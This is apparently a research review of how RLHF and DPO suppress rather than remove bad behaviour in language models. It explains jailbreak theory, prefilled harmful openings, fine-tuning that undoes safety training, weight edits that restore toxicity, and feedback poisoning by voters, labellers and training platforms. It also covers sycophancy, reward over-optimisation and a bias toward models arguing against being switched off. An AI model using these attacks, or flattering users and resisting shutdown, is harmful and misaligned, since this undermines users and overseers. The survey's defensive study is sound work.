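$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

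Here $\epsilon$ is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved component. The quantity $d$, which Wolf and colleagues call $\beta$, measures how strongly each further sentence distinguishes the two components. Picking the best of $n$ answers, as in rejection sampling, only adds $\log n$ inside the brackets. A conversation is harder for the attacker, since each polite refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component.

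Splitting the model into a better and a worse component is a mild assumption, because any mixture of text sources can be sorted this way. The requirement that the worse component behave badly after every possible prompt is more demanding. Each new sentence drawn from that component must also further distinguish it from the better one, however long the text already is.

A real model might not meet these conditions. If training had taught it to refuse after a run of hostile text, adding more would no longer help an attacker. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. Its proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model.

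Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, to express disagreeable attitudes, then fed text sampled from the copy to the original. The original's behaviour turned negative after roughly three sentences, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimates of $\alpha$ for such behaviours ran from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion. The estimates are rough fits, and the behaviours were expressed attitudes, not dangerous instructions. If the estimates are even nearly right, a very small starting probability gave little protection.

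Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They used SFT or DPO to suppress a behaviour that a GPT-2 model already had, then put examples of it in the prompt. A formula based on Bayesian updating accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. They also fitted the formula to real instruction-tuned models. The results support the idea that evidence accumulates over the prompt more than they support the theorem's particular mixture.

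Wolf's team also estimated that $d$ was about five times larger in the RLHF model than in its pretrained counterpart, so RLHF may make a bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. The team leaves this as an open conjecture. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2024) present it less cautiously in their survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, under a heading about increased vulnerabilities from RLHF. Comparing two models on two attitudes is not enough to establish that RLHF makes models easier to attack.

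### What DPO does to toxicity inside a model

If RLHF only suppresses behaviour, the machinery that produced it should still be in the weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They concentrated on the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which make up much of each layer. The output of a block is a sum of fixed vectors:

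$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. The number $m_i$ scales this effect and depends on how well the current internal state $x$ matches a second vector, $k_i$. Here $\sigma$ is the block's activation function, not the logistic function in the earlier formulas.

Lee's team trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state, with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 vectors $v_i$ that pointed most closely in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these promoted swear words and insults.

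The researchers then generated 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and trained the model on them with DPO. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed: every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors remained, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it activated them less.

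To check this explanation, the researchers enlarged the $k_i$ of just seven toxic vectors, which made them easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the training, and the model's general language quality did not suffer. Reversing the training this way requires access to the weights.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found that damping the most toxic vectors explains only part of DPO's benefit. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors to their values after DPO. This reproduced about 24% of the benefit in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in another model.

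The rest came from small shifts spread across the network. Some reduced the activation of vectors that promote toxicity, and others increased the activation of vectors that oppose it. Copying all the helpful shifts into the original models worked better than DPO in two of them and slightly worse in the other two.

Yang and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that DPO works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons. They also found that the MLP vectors hardly changed direction, which fits the claim that DPO leaves most of the model's original mechanisms in place. Both studies cover DPO and toxic language in models of at most 8 billion parameters. Neither shows that PPO, or the much longer training of a commercial model, works the same way.

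### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They suspected that safety training had changed little beyond these opening words.

The first test used base models without safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with a short apology and refusal. For Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models to continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making a refusal opening more likely.

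They then compared the chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers written in advance. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ shows why this matters:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and anyone who can supply the start of the answer bypasses that factor. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never produced harmful content without supplied tokens, but it did so in 42.1% of cases when Qi's team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

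Qi and colleagues argue that because an RLHF policy trains on its own answers, it gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening once it nearly always opens with a refusal.

Newer theoretical work traces shallow alignment to the way models write, one token after another. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that this makes SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their learning signal on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result from a model's tendency to continue as it began. If the opening already determines what follows, later predictions have small gradients, so a training update barely changes them. On this account, the problem doesn't depend on the alignment objective, so it isn't specific to human feedback and human feedback doesn't fix it.

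Developers can make the effect extend further into an answer. Qi's team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 artificial examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives the attack success rates on the 330 requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
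| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its resistance improved most against the attack that the new examples resembled, and much less against attacks that use optimised text.

This repair used SFT, but preference training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces training pairs in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. Changing the order of the data can apparently make a large difference even within DPO.

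A model that refuses only at the start of an answer may also detect harm much later, even if it continues the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then examined the model's internal state there. That state clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. A developer could use this signal to stop a harmful answer partway through.

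### Drifting back towards pretraining

The evidence so far concerns models whose weights stay fixed, apart from deliberate edits and repairs, but developers and their customers often train models further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models trained further tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The paper's term for this tendency is elasticity.

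The theory treats a language model as a compressor of its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. When the model is trained further on a small new dataset, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

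The derivation assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape. It also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas real training uses them in sequence, and the most recent data may have an outsized influence. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretrained state. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

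Some of the faster drop is unsurprising because a safer model has further to fall, but that doesn't explain why it would end up below a model with less safety training. A larger gap in the evidence is that both stages used only SFT, with no preference training.

Newer work has the same gap. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models in one direction for varying numbers of steps, then reversed the training. Performance quickly returned to its baseline however long the first stage had lasted. The experiments started from base models so that earlier alignment, such as RLHF, would not confound the results. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger this return.

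Qi's team fine-tuned chat models that had already been through safety training. Six updates on a set of 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. This shows how easily further training can undo the effects of safety training, but the new data taught harm directly, so the result isn't evidence that the model drifted back to its pretrained behavior.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test. Summaries of everyday conversations raised Llama's rate to 23.4%, whereas Gemma's went from 1.8% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised Llama's rate to only 3.3%. If elasticity is a general property of language models, its strength must vary widely with the model and the data.

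Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens kept Llama's rate at 3.2% after training on the conversation summaries and 4.6% after training on the harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit, but it would not stop someone who has downloaded the weights and trains them independently.

### How rare is rare enough

Defenders of RLHF can accept most of this and reply that making failures rare enough is sufficient. For ordinary use, this is a reasonable reply. A behaviour that appears in 0.02% of answers to the prompts that invite it will seldom trouble anyone, and a company can plan for the few cases that still occur.

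Someone who wants the bad answer can keep asking. If each attempt has a 0.02% chance of producing it, ten thousand independent attempts have a better than 80% chance of at least one success. If the chance is two in a hundred million, the same number of attempts would almost certainly fail. Whether suppression is enough therefore depends on the actual probability and whether the attacker can change it. Llama 2 7B Chat produced essentially no harmful answers to the 330 requests under normal settings, but repeated sampling with varied settings produced a harmful answer to 54.9% of them.

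Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might act as a guardrail, because their theorem implies that a better-aligned model takes a longer hostile prompt to make it misbehave. But they estimate that about three sentences are enough for Llama 2, so the limit would have to be too short for most real uses.

### When preferences change what a model states as fact

Preference training can also add bad outputs, which the word "suppression" does not describe. Users' votes can train a model to state as fact a false claim that it would hardly ever have made before.

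The formula for the ideal policy allows for this because it can raise probabilities as well as lower them. With the same reward gap of 2 and $\beta$ of 0.5, a claim that the reference model made 1% of the time rises to about 36%, and a few more points of reward would make it the usual answer. The earlier answer keeps some probability, so a suitable prompt might still recover it, but whoever supplied the votes has changed the answer for people who simply ask the question.

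## The view that feedback is itself open to manipulation

Developers who train a model on feedback let other people's judgements change its weights, and they rarely know why someone preferred one answer to another. An attacker can therefore manipulate the model by giving misleading feedback, which would be impossible if the developer never collected any. Critics argue that this makes RLHF worse than a method that merely fails to remove a weakness, because RLHF adds one.

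Such an attack is also hard to spot. A dishonest label looks exactly like an honest one, and honest labellers often disagree.

### Who can touch the feedback

| Who | What they control | What they usually don't control |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | the labels on the pairs they receive | the prompts, the answers and other people's labels |
| Ordinary user | the prompt and the vote | the wording of the answer |
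| Supplier of a public preference dataset | the prompts, both answers and the labels | how a developer filters the data or mixes it with other data |
| Operator of a training platform | the customer's labels, the reward model and the training code | which data the customer brings |
| The model in training | the answers that people compare | the labels |

Labellers with an agenda have the least control, but theory suggests that even one can do damage. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat labelling as a kind of voting. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce the group's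 average benefit almost to zero. In the proof, this labeller disagrees with everyone else and gains influence over the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

Making the method strategyproof can reduce its benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable benefit, or one fortieth for a team of 40, the size of Ouyang's. These are worst-case results, and the proofs assume that each labeller's reward is a linear function of known features, so they show what can happen rather than what usually happens.

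In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that users can teach a model false claims by voting on its answers, even though they can't write those answers themselves. Their simulated attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, then votes for the false one. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A tenth of the 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model's choice of the false claim rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a routine check would have missed the change.

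The attack worked much less well on open-ended questions. The same amount of poison didn't make the model describe the invented animal in its own words, and even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model towards a habit it already has more easily than they can teach it a new fact. The effect was far weaker under DPO than under KTO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

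The supplier of a preference dataset writes both answers in each pair, so they don't need to get the model to produce either one. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, review earlier attacks of this kind. In some, the attacker inserted pairs that taught the reward model to overvalue text containing chosen keywords. In another, a small number of pairs favouring lists, bold text, links or emojis was enough to bias the trained model's formatting. They object that such attacks often assume access to the entire preference dataset. This objection is fair for developers who collect their own data but weak for those who download it.

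One proposed attack comes from the training platform, the software or service that a customer uses to run RLHF. A classifier hidden in the platform searches the customer's preference pairs for a topic chosen by the attacker and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Jobs on other topics run normally, so the platform appears to work properly.

In the experiment, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech and supplied 6,192 pairs, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Swapping all the labels in that quarter lowered the accuracy of a small reward model, DistilBERT, from 65.7% to 59.1%. The accuracy of a reward model based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4%, and only to 66.0% when half of those labels were swapped. A customer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the tampering. Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three sizes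 of GPT-2 with PPO. Models trained on corrupted rewards generally wrote answers that the clean reward model scored lower, though the pattern varied with model size.

This is weak evidence of harm. The largest model had 762 million parameters, no person rated the answers, and the clean reward model that scored them was accurate only about two-thirds of the time. A dishonest platform could just as well corrupt the SFT data or the finished weights, so the threat isn't specific to RLHF. Preference labels are a convenient target because swapping them leaves every text in the dataset unchanged, so a customer who searched the data for suspicious sentences wouldn't detect the swap.

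### How an error in the reward model spreads

A bad SFT example teaches the model to imitate one text, but a bad preference pair changes the reward model, which scores every answer the policy writes. If the reward model learns to overvalue something, the error affects every prompt used in that stage, including prompts on subjects the person responsible never considered. PPO then makes the error worse because it trains the policy to produce whatever scores well.

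The formula for the ideal policy shows that a small error in the reward model can greatly change the model's answers. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus $b$ to any answer with some irrelevant feature. Training multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.6 and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^6$, or about 400, and a feature that appeared in 10% of answers would appear in about 98%.

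Reward models are useful because they extend a limited set of ratings to outputs that nobody has rated. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a chatbot on feedback from members of the public. Training directly on the users' ratings brought no significant gain, but the chatbot improved when the researchers first trained a reward model and used it to label the rest of the conversations. If the reward model had been trained on false ratings, it would have spread their errors just as widely.

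OpenAI has described an accidental case in its own products. One of the reward signals used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that did not, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and that the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Nobody planted this error and it did little harm, but it shows that a narrow mistake in a reward can spread through a commercial model and reach its successor before the developer understands it.

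Poisoned SFT examples can also affect new prompts, as Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor did. The argument that reward models are the more serious target is based on how many answers they score and on the optimisation that follows, not on a direct comparison of the two kinds of poisoning.

### Alignment tampering

The model in training can also distort the feedback, even if every annotator is honest. If a model's better answers also tend to share some bias, people will choose those answers for their quality, but the labels don't record why, so training will reward the bias too. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. Despite the name, it requires only a correlation between quality and bias in the model's answers, not intent.

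They built a model with such a correlation by using SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answers when a prompt contained a certain common phrase. One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, while the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

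In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself. Human judgments showed the same pattern. Twenty people picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts. Only the best answer contained the keyword in 36.1% of cases, and only the worst answer did in 1.3%.

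The reward model learned to score answers higher when they contained the keyword. Hahm and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new prompts, using pairs of answers that were similar except for the keyword, and it gave the answer with the keyword the higher score 76.9% of the time. The average gap was about 0.6 points, the size of the bonus in the calculation above.

Before RLHF, 19% of the model's answers to a sample of ordinary prompts contained the keyword. After PPO or DPO, practically 100% did. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source collection contain the trigger phrase, so the behaviour must have spread to prompts without it. Best-of-16 sampling, a form of rejection sampling, raised the rate from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also judged that the answers had improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

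The same thing happened under best-of-16 sampling with nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, claims that one sex is superior, and arguments by the model against being switched off.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built another version of the model whose answers were similarly good with and without the keyword, and best-of-16 sampling didn't increase the keyword's frequency. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, its frequency rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. The link between quality and bias therefore causes the effect, even when that link is weak.

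The main result has a less alarming interpretation. The starting model could hardly write a good answer without the keyword, so any method that selects for quality would have selected the keyword too. Hahm and colleagues found this with four independent reward models. All four gave lower scores to answers with the keyword, other things being equal, but using them for best-of-n sampling still made the keyword more frequent. Nothing had corrupted the reward in that experiment, and the problem came entirely from the answers available for selection.

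A further test separates the two explanations. The researchers used PPO to train two models without the built-in link, with reward models that had learned from the distorted preference pairs. The keyword's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. These increases are much smaller than the headline result, but they are better evidence that distorted feedback can carry a bias into another model, as might happen if a developer published the pairs and others trained on them.

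The main caveat is that the researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the starting model, and made the answers without the keyword very bad. They say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. Milder links seem likely, since well-written answers may share a tone, a political slant or a tendency to flatter, but nobody has shown that one grows to close to 100% in an ordinary model. Existing methods for making reward models more robust reduced the bias but also lowered quality somewhat.

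### Trolls among chatbot users

Researchers worried about malicious feedback before RLHF became standard for chatbots. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to post abuse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if a system learned from a crowd that included such users.

A small classifier learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using about 200 messages labelled by simulated users. With honest users, it made errors on 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing every false label by hand would have lowered it to 8%, so most of the increase came from the false labels and only a little from having less data.

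Trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly, so a filter can look at a user's whole record instead of judging each label alone. The best filter of this kind cut the error rate to 12%. It failed against trolls who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training on their labels gave an error rate of 21%. None of the six filters improved on that, and most raised it to between 28% and 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the filters had little to check the trolls' labels against.

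The experiment used a classifier, not a language model trained with RLHF. A reward model also turns people's labels into a score, so it probably has the same weakness, but the assumption that half the users are trolls is extreme.

### What happens in deployed systems

Defenders of RLHF can fairly object that these are largely laboratory constructions. The researchers chose the biases, simulated the trolls and mixed the poisoned votes into the data themselves. None attacked a commercial product through its feedback buttons. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

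The best public evidence from a real service comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations with it, although their cut-off was fairly arbitrary. Much of the feedback from these conversations still seemed genuine. Independent crowdworkers rated 80.9% of the liked messages in these conversations as good, compared with 76.6% of the unrated ones.

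The researchers also removed users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions. This raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Either few users were voting dishonestly or the filter missed many who were. BlenderBot was a research demonstration, and its users had little to gain by corrupting it.

The incentive to manipulate feedback is stronger on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, because a high rank is valuable to a developer. These votes have the same form as preference pairs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site lacked defences such as bot protection. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough, using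 a method that also exploits votes on models other than the one being promoted. Both results come from simulations or historical votes, so they show only that rigging was feasible. The site's developers have since worked on defences, including logins and tests to keep out bots.

Feedback can also push a model in a harmful direction even when nobody plans to corrupt it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' replies in two large collections of real conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Some users were trying to get round the model's safety training and used praise to encourage it to comply. A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would therefore reward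 some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone deliberately changing a commercial chatbot by corrupting the feedback it trains on. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers rarely publish their feedback data, so outsiders can't check it for attacks. A careful attack would also look much like a change in users' tastes.

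## Whether outputs become more stable

A model can be consistent across repeated samples but not across rewordings or updates, and training can improve one kind of stability while making another worse. A fourth kind of stability is confidence that matches accuracy, since people need to know when to rely on an answer.

RLHF makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, at least in short texts. There is less evidence on the other three kinds of stability, and much of it is unfavourable.

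### Repeated answers to one prompt

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied a model's outputs were before and after PPO. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they then sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the PPO model. To measure variety, they counted the distinct runs of words in each set of 16, compared the summaries' meanings using a separate language model, and checked how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another.

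PPO made the summaries much less varied on the first two measures but made no meaningful difference to the measure of contradictions, so there was no sign that they disagreed less about the facts. This distinction matters for stability because a shop's customers can accept varied phrasing as long as the refund period stays the same.

The researchers also compared summaries of different posts. PPO reduced variety across posts only slightly, but they take the drop as evidence of mode collapse, a drift towards one style of text whatever the input. The reward model can't fully explain the drop, because when they used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across posts stayed as high as before or rose on the same two measures.

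Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both the quality of outputs and their variety for a given post. Under the formula for the ideal policy, a stronger penalty should restore variety, because it pulls the policy towards the more varied reference model. They don't explain the result, but it is another sign that the formula is only a rough guide to what PPO does.

The result held for a second family of models in five sizes, but only for summaries. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions. They suspect that their measures are better suited to short outputs, and that the longer answers RLHF models tend to write make the comparison less reliable.

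More recent work has mostly studied mathematics and verifiable rewards. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared 7-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems and found that SFT increased the number of plausible next words at each step, while reinforcement learning reduced it. But *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that SFT also reduces variety if it goes on too long. A model trained until it had almost memorised its examples had an average next-word entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for a moderately trained one. Some of the sameness in a finished chat model may therefore come from SFT, before any preference training.

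### When sameness is a loss

Variation in a model's answers is rarely useful when a question has one right answer. If the model usually gets it right, making its usual answer more frequent also makes it more accurate. Consistency helps with refusals too, because a model that lapses once in fifty attempts may still give a persistent user what they want.

Variety is valuable when someone will choose among the answers, and Kirk's team mentions stories, red-teaming and rejection sampling as examples. The harm from losing variety is clearest in mathematics, where researchers can count how many problems a model solves in one attempt and how many it solves in at least one of several. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about 10 with one attempt each and about 81 with 16 attempts each. If training makes it solve 15 of them every time and the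 other 85 never, its first-attempt score rises from about 10 to 15, but extra attempts solve no more problems.

The real effect is milder. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, the overtrained model solved 15.8% of problems on the first attempt and the moderately trained one 15.2%, so a developer who looked only at first attempts would have picked the overtrained model. But further attempts added 11.2 percentage points for the overtrained model and 15.3 for the moderately trained one.

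More stable outputs can also hide a model's uncertainty. A user who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers learns that the model is uncertain, but gets no such warning if it repeats the same wrong answer.

### Confidence and accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, says that pretrained models are often well calibrated but that RLHF models may lose this, because their probabilities shift towards answers that were already likely. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on part of a standard multiple-choice test rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

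A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can't tell apart a large group of two-option questions, and the first option is right 70% of the time. A calibrated model gives that option a probability of 70%. If we then train the model with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.7 for the first option and 0.3 for the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the first option by $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55.

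| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first option | 70% | 99% |
| Chance that two samples agree | 58% | 98% |
| Accuracy of a sampled answer | 58% | 70% |

The model has become steadier and more accurate, but its probabilities are now badly misleading. This happened even though the reward worked correctly. Right answers were rewarded and expressions of doubt were not, so the best policy is to put all the probability on the more likely option.

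This concerns the probabilities inside the model, which most users never see. A model with distorted probabilities could still write "I'm not sure" in the right places if its training rewarded that. The GPT-4 figures don't show whether this happens. They also compare a base model with a finished one, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

### Rewording a question, with or without an opinion in it

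The evidence on simple rewording of prompts is indirect. Kirk's team tested whether quality holds up on unfamiliar inputs, using GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer. PPO did better than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Switching from Reddit posts to news articles lowered quality about equally for both, but PPO lost much less than SFT on instructions with several steps, the hardest change the team tried. A model that does better on unfamiliar prompts probably also does better on unfamiliar phrasings. However, two good answers can disagree, and the team did not compare answers to different wordings of the same question.

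Much more is known about rewordings that reveal what the user would like to hear. A sycophantic model praises an essay more when the user claims to have written it, or drops a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?" In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found this behaviour in five leading assistants from three companies. They also found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. Training on such preferences teaches a model to let its answer depend on the user's opinion, which makes its outputs less stable.

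The problem can arise even when a careful developer uses ordinary data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf DPO pipeline on Dolci, the open preference data released with Olmo 3. They report that the model began giving sycophantic answers and resisted jailbreaks less well than it had after SFT. If these preference pairs came from a heuristic or an AI judge, as most pairs in Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage did, a model can become sycophantic without any human rater favoring flattery.

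Bhalla's team explains such side effects by treating the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as accuracy, warmth or agreement with the user, of which a preference label reports only the total. One of their remedies subtracts the unwanted part:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. To test it, they rewrote the training data for 5% of prompts so that Llama 3.1 8B picked up traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance. The correction substantially reduced the traits, as did two other remedies that change the prompt or the model's internal state during training. Deleting words that expressed the trait from the data worked less reliably for diffuse traits. Conflict avoidance seems to be one of these, since it rarely depends on any particular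 word. All these methods require someone to name the unwanted concept first.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

More training against the same reward model can make all of this worse through reward over-optimisation. At first the policy learns to produce answers that people would prefer. Later it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls.

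Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled preference pairs, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The researchers could thus plot the "true" score, from the large model, against the policy's distance from its starting point, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

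$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

and for picking the best of $n$ answers it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ is how fast errors offset that improvement. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better curves.

The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, or a divergence of 20. The curve falls back to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its divergence. A developer therefore has some room to overshoot the peak before training makes the model worse than it was at the start. However, the reward model's own score does not show where the peak is.

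A KL penalty didn't improve the true score that a policy reached at a given distance, and mainly had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The experiments used a reward model in place of people throughout, so the exact shape of the curve could be different for human judgements. Bai and colleagues' split reward models, which disagreed once training had gone far enough, suggest the same problem without relying on that substitution.

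Reward models can remain fairly accurate on topics they were not trained on. Kirk's reward model predicted human choices between Reddit summaries 75.8% of the time, and between summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, 71.6% of the time. However, nobody had optimised those news summaries to score highly on the reward model. New topics seem to be a smaller danger than answers that training has selected for their high scores.

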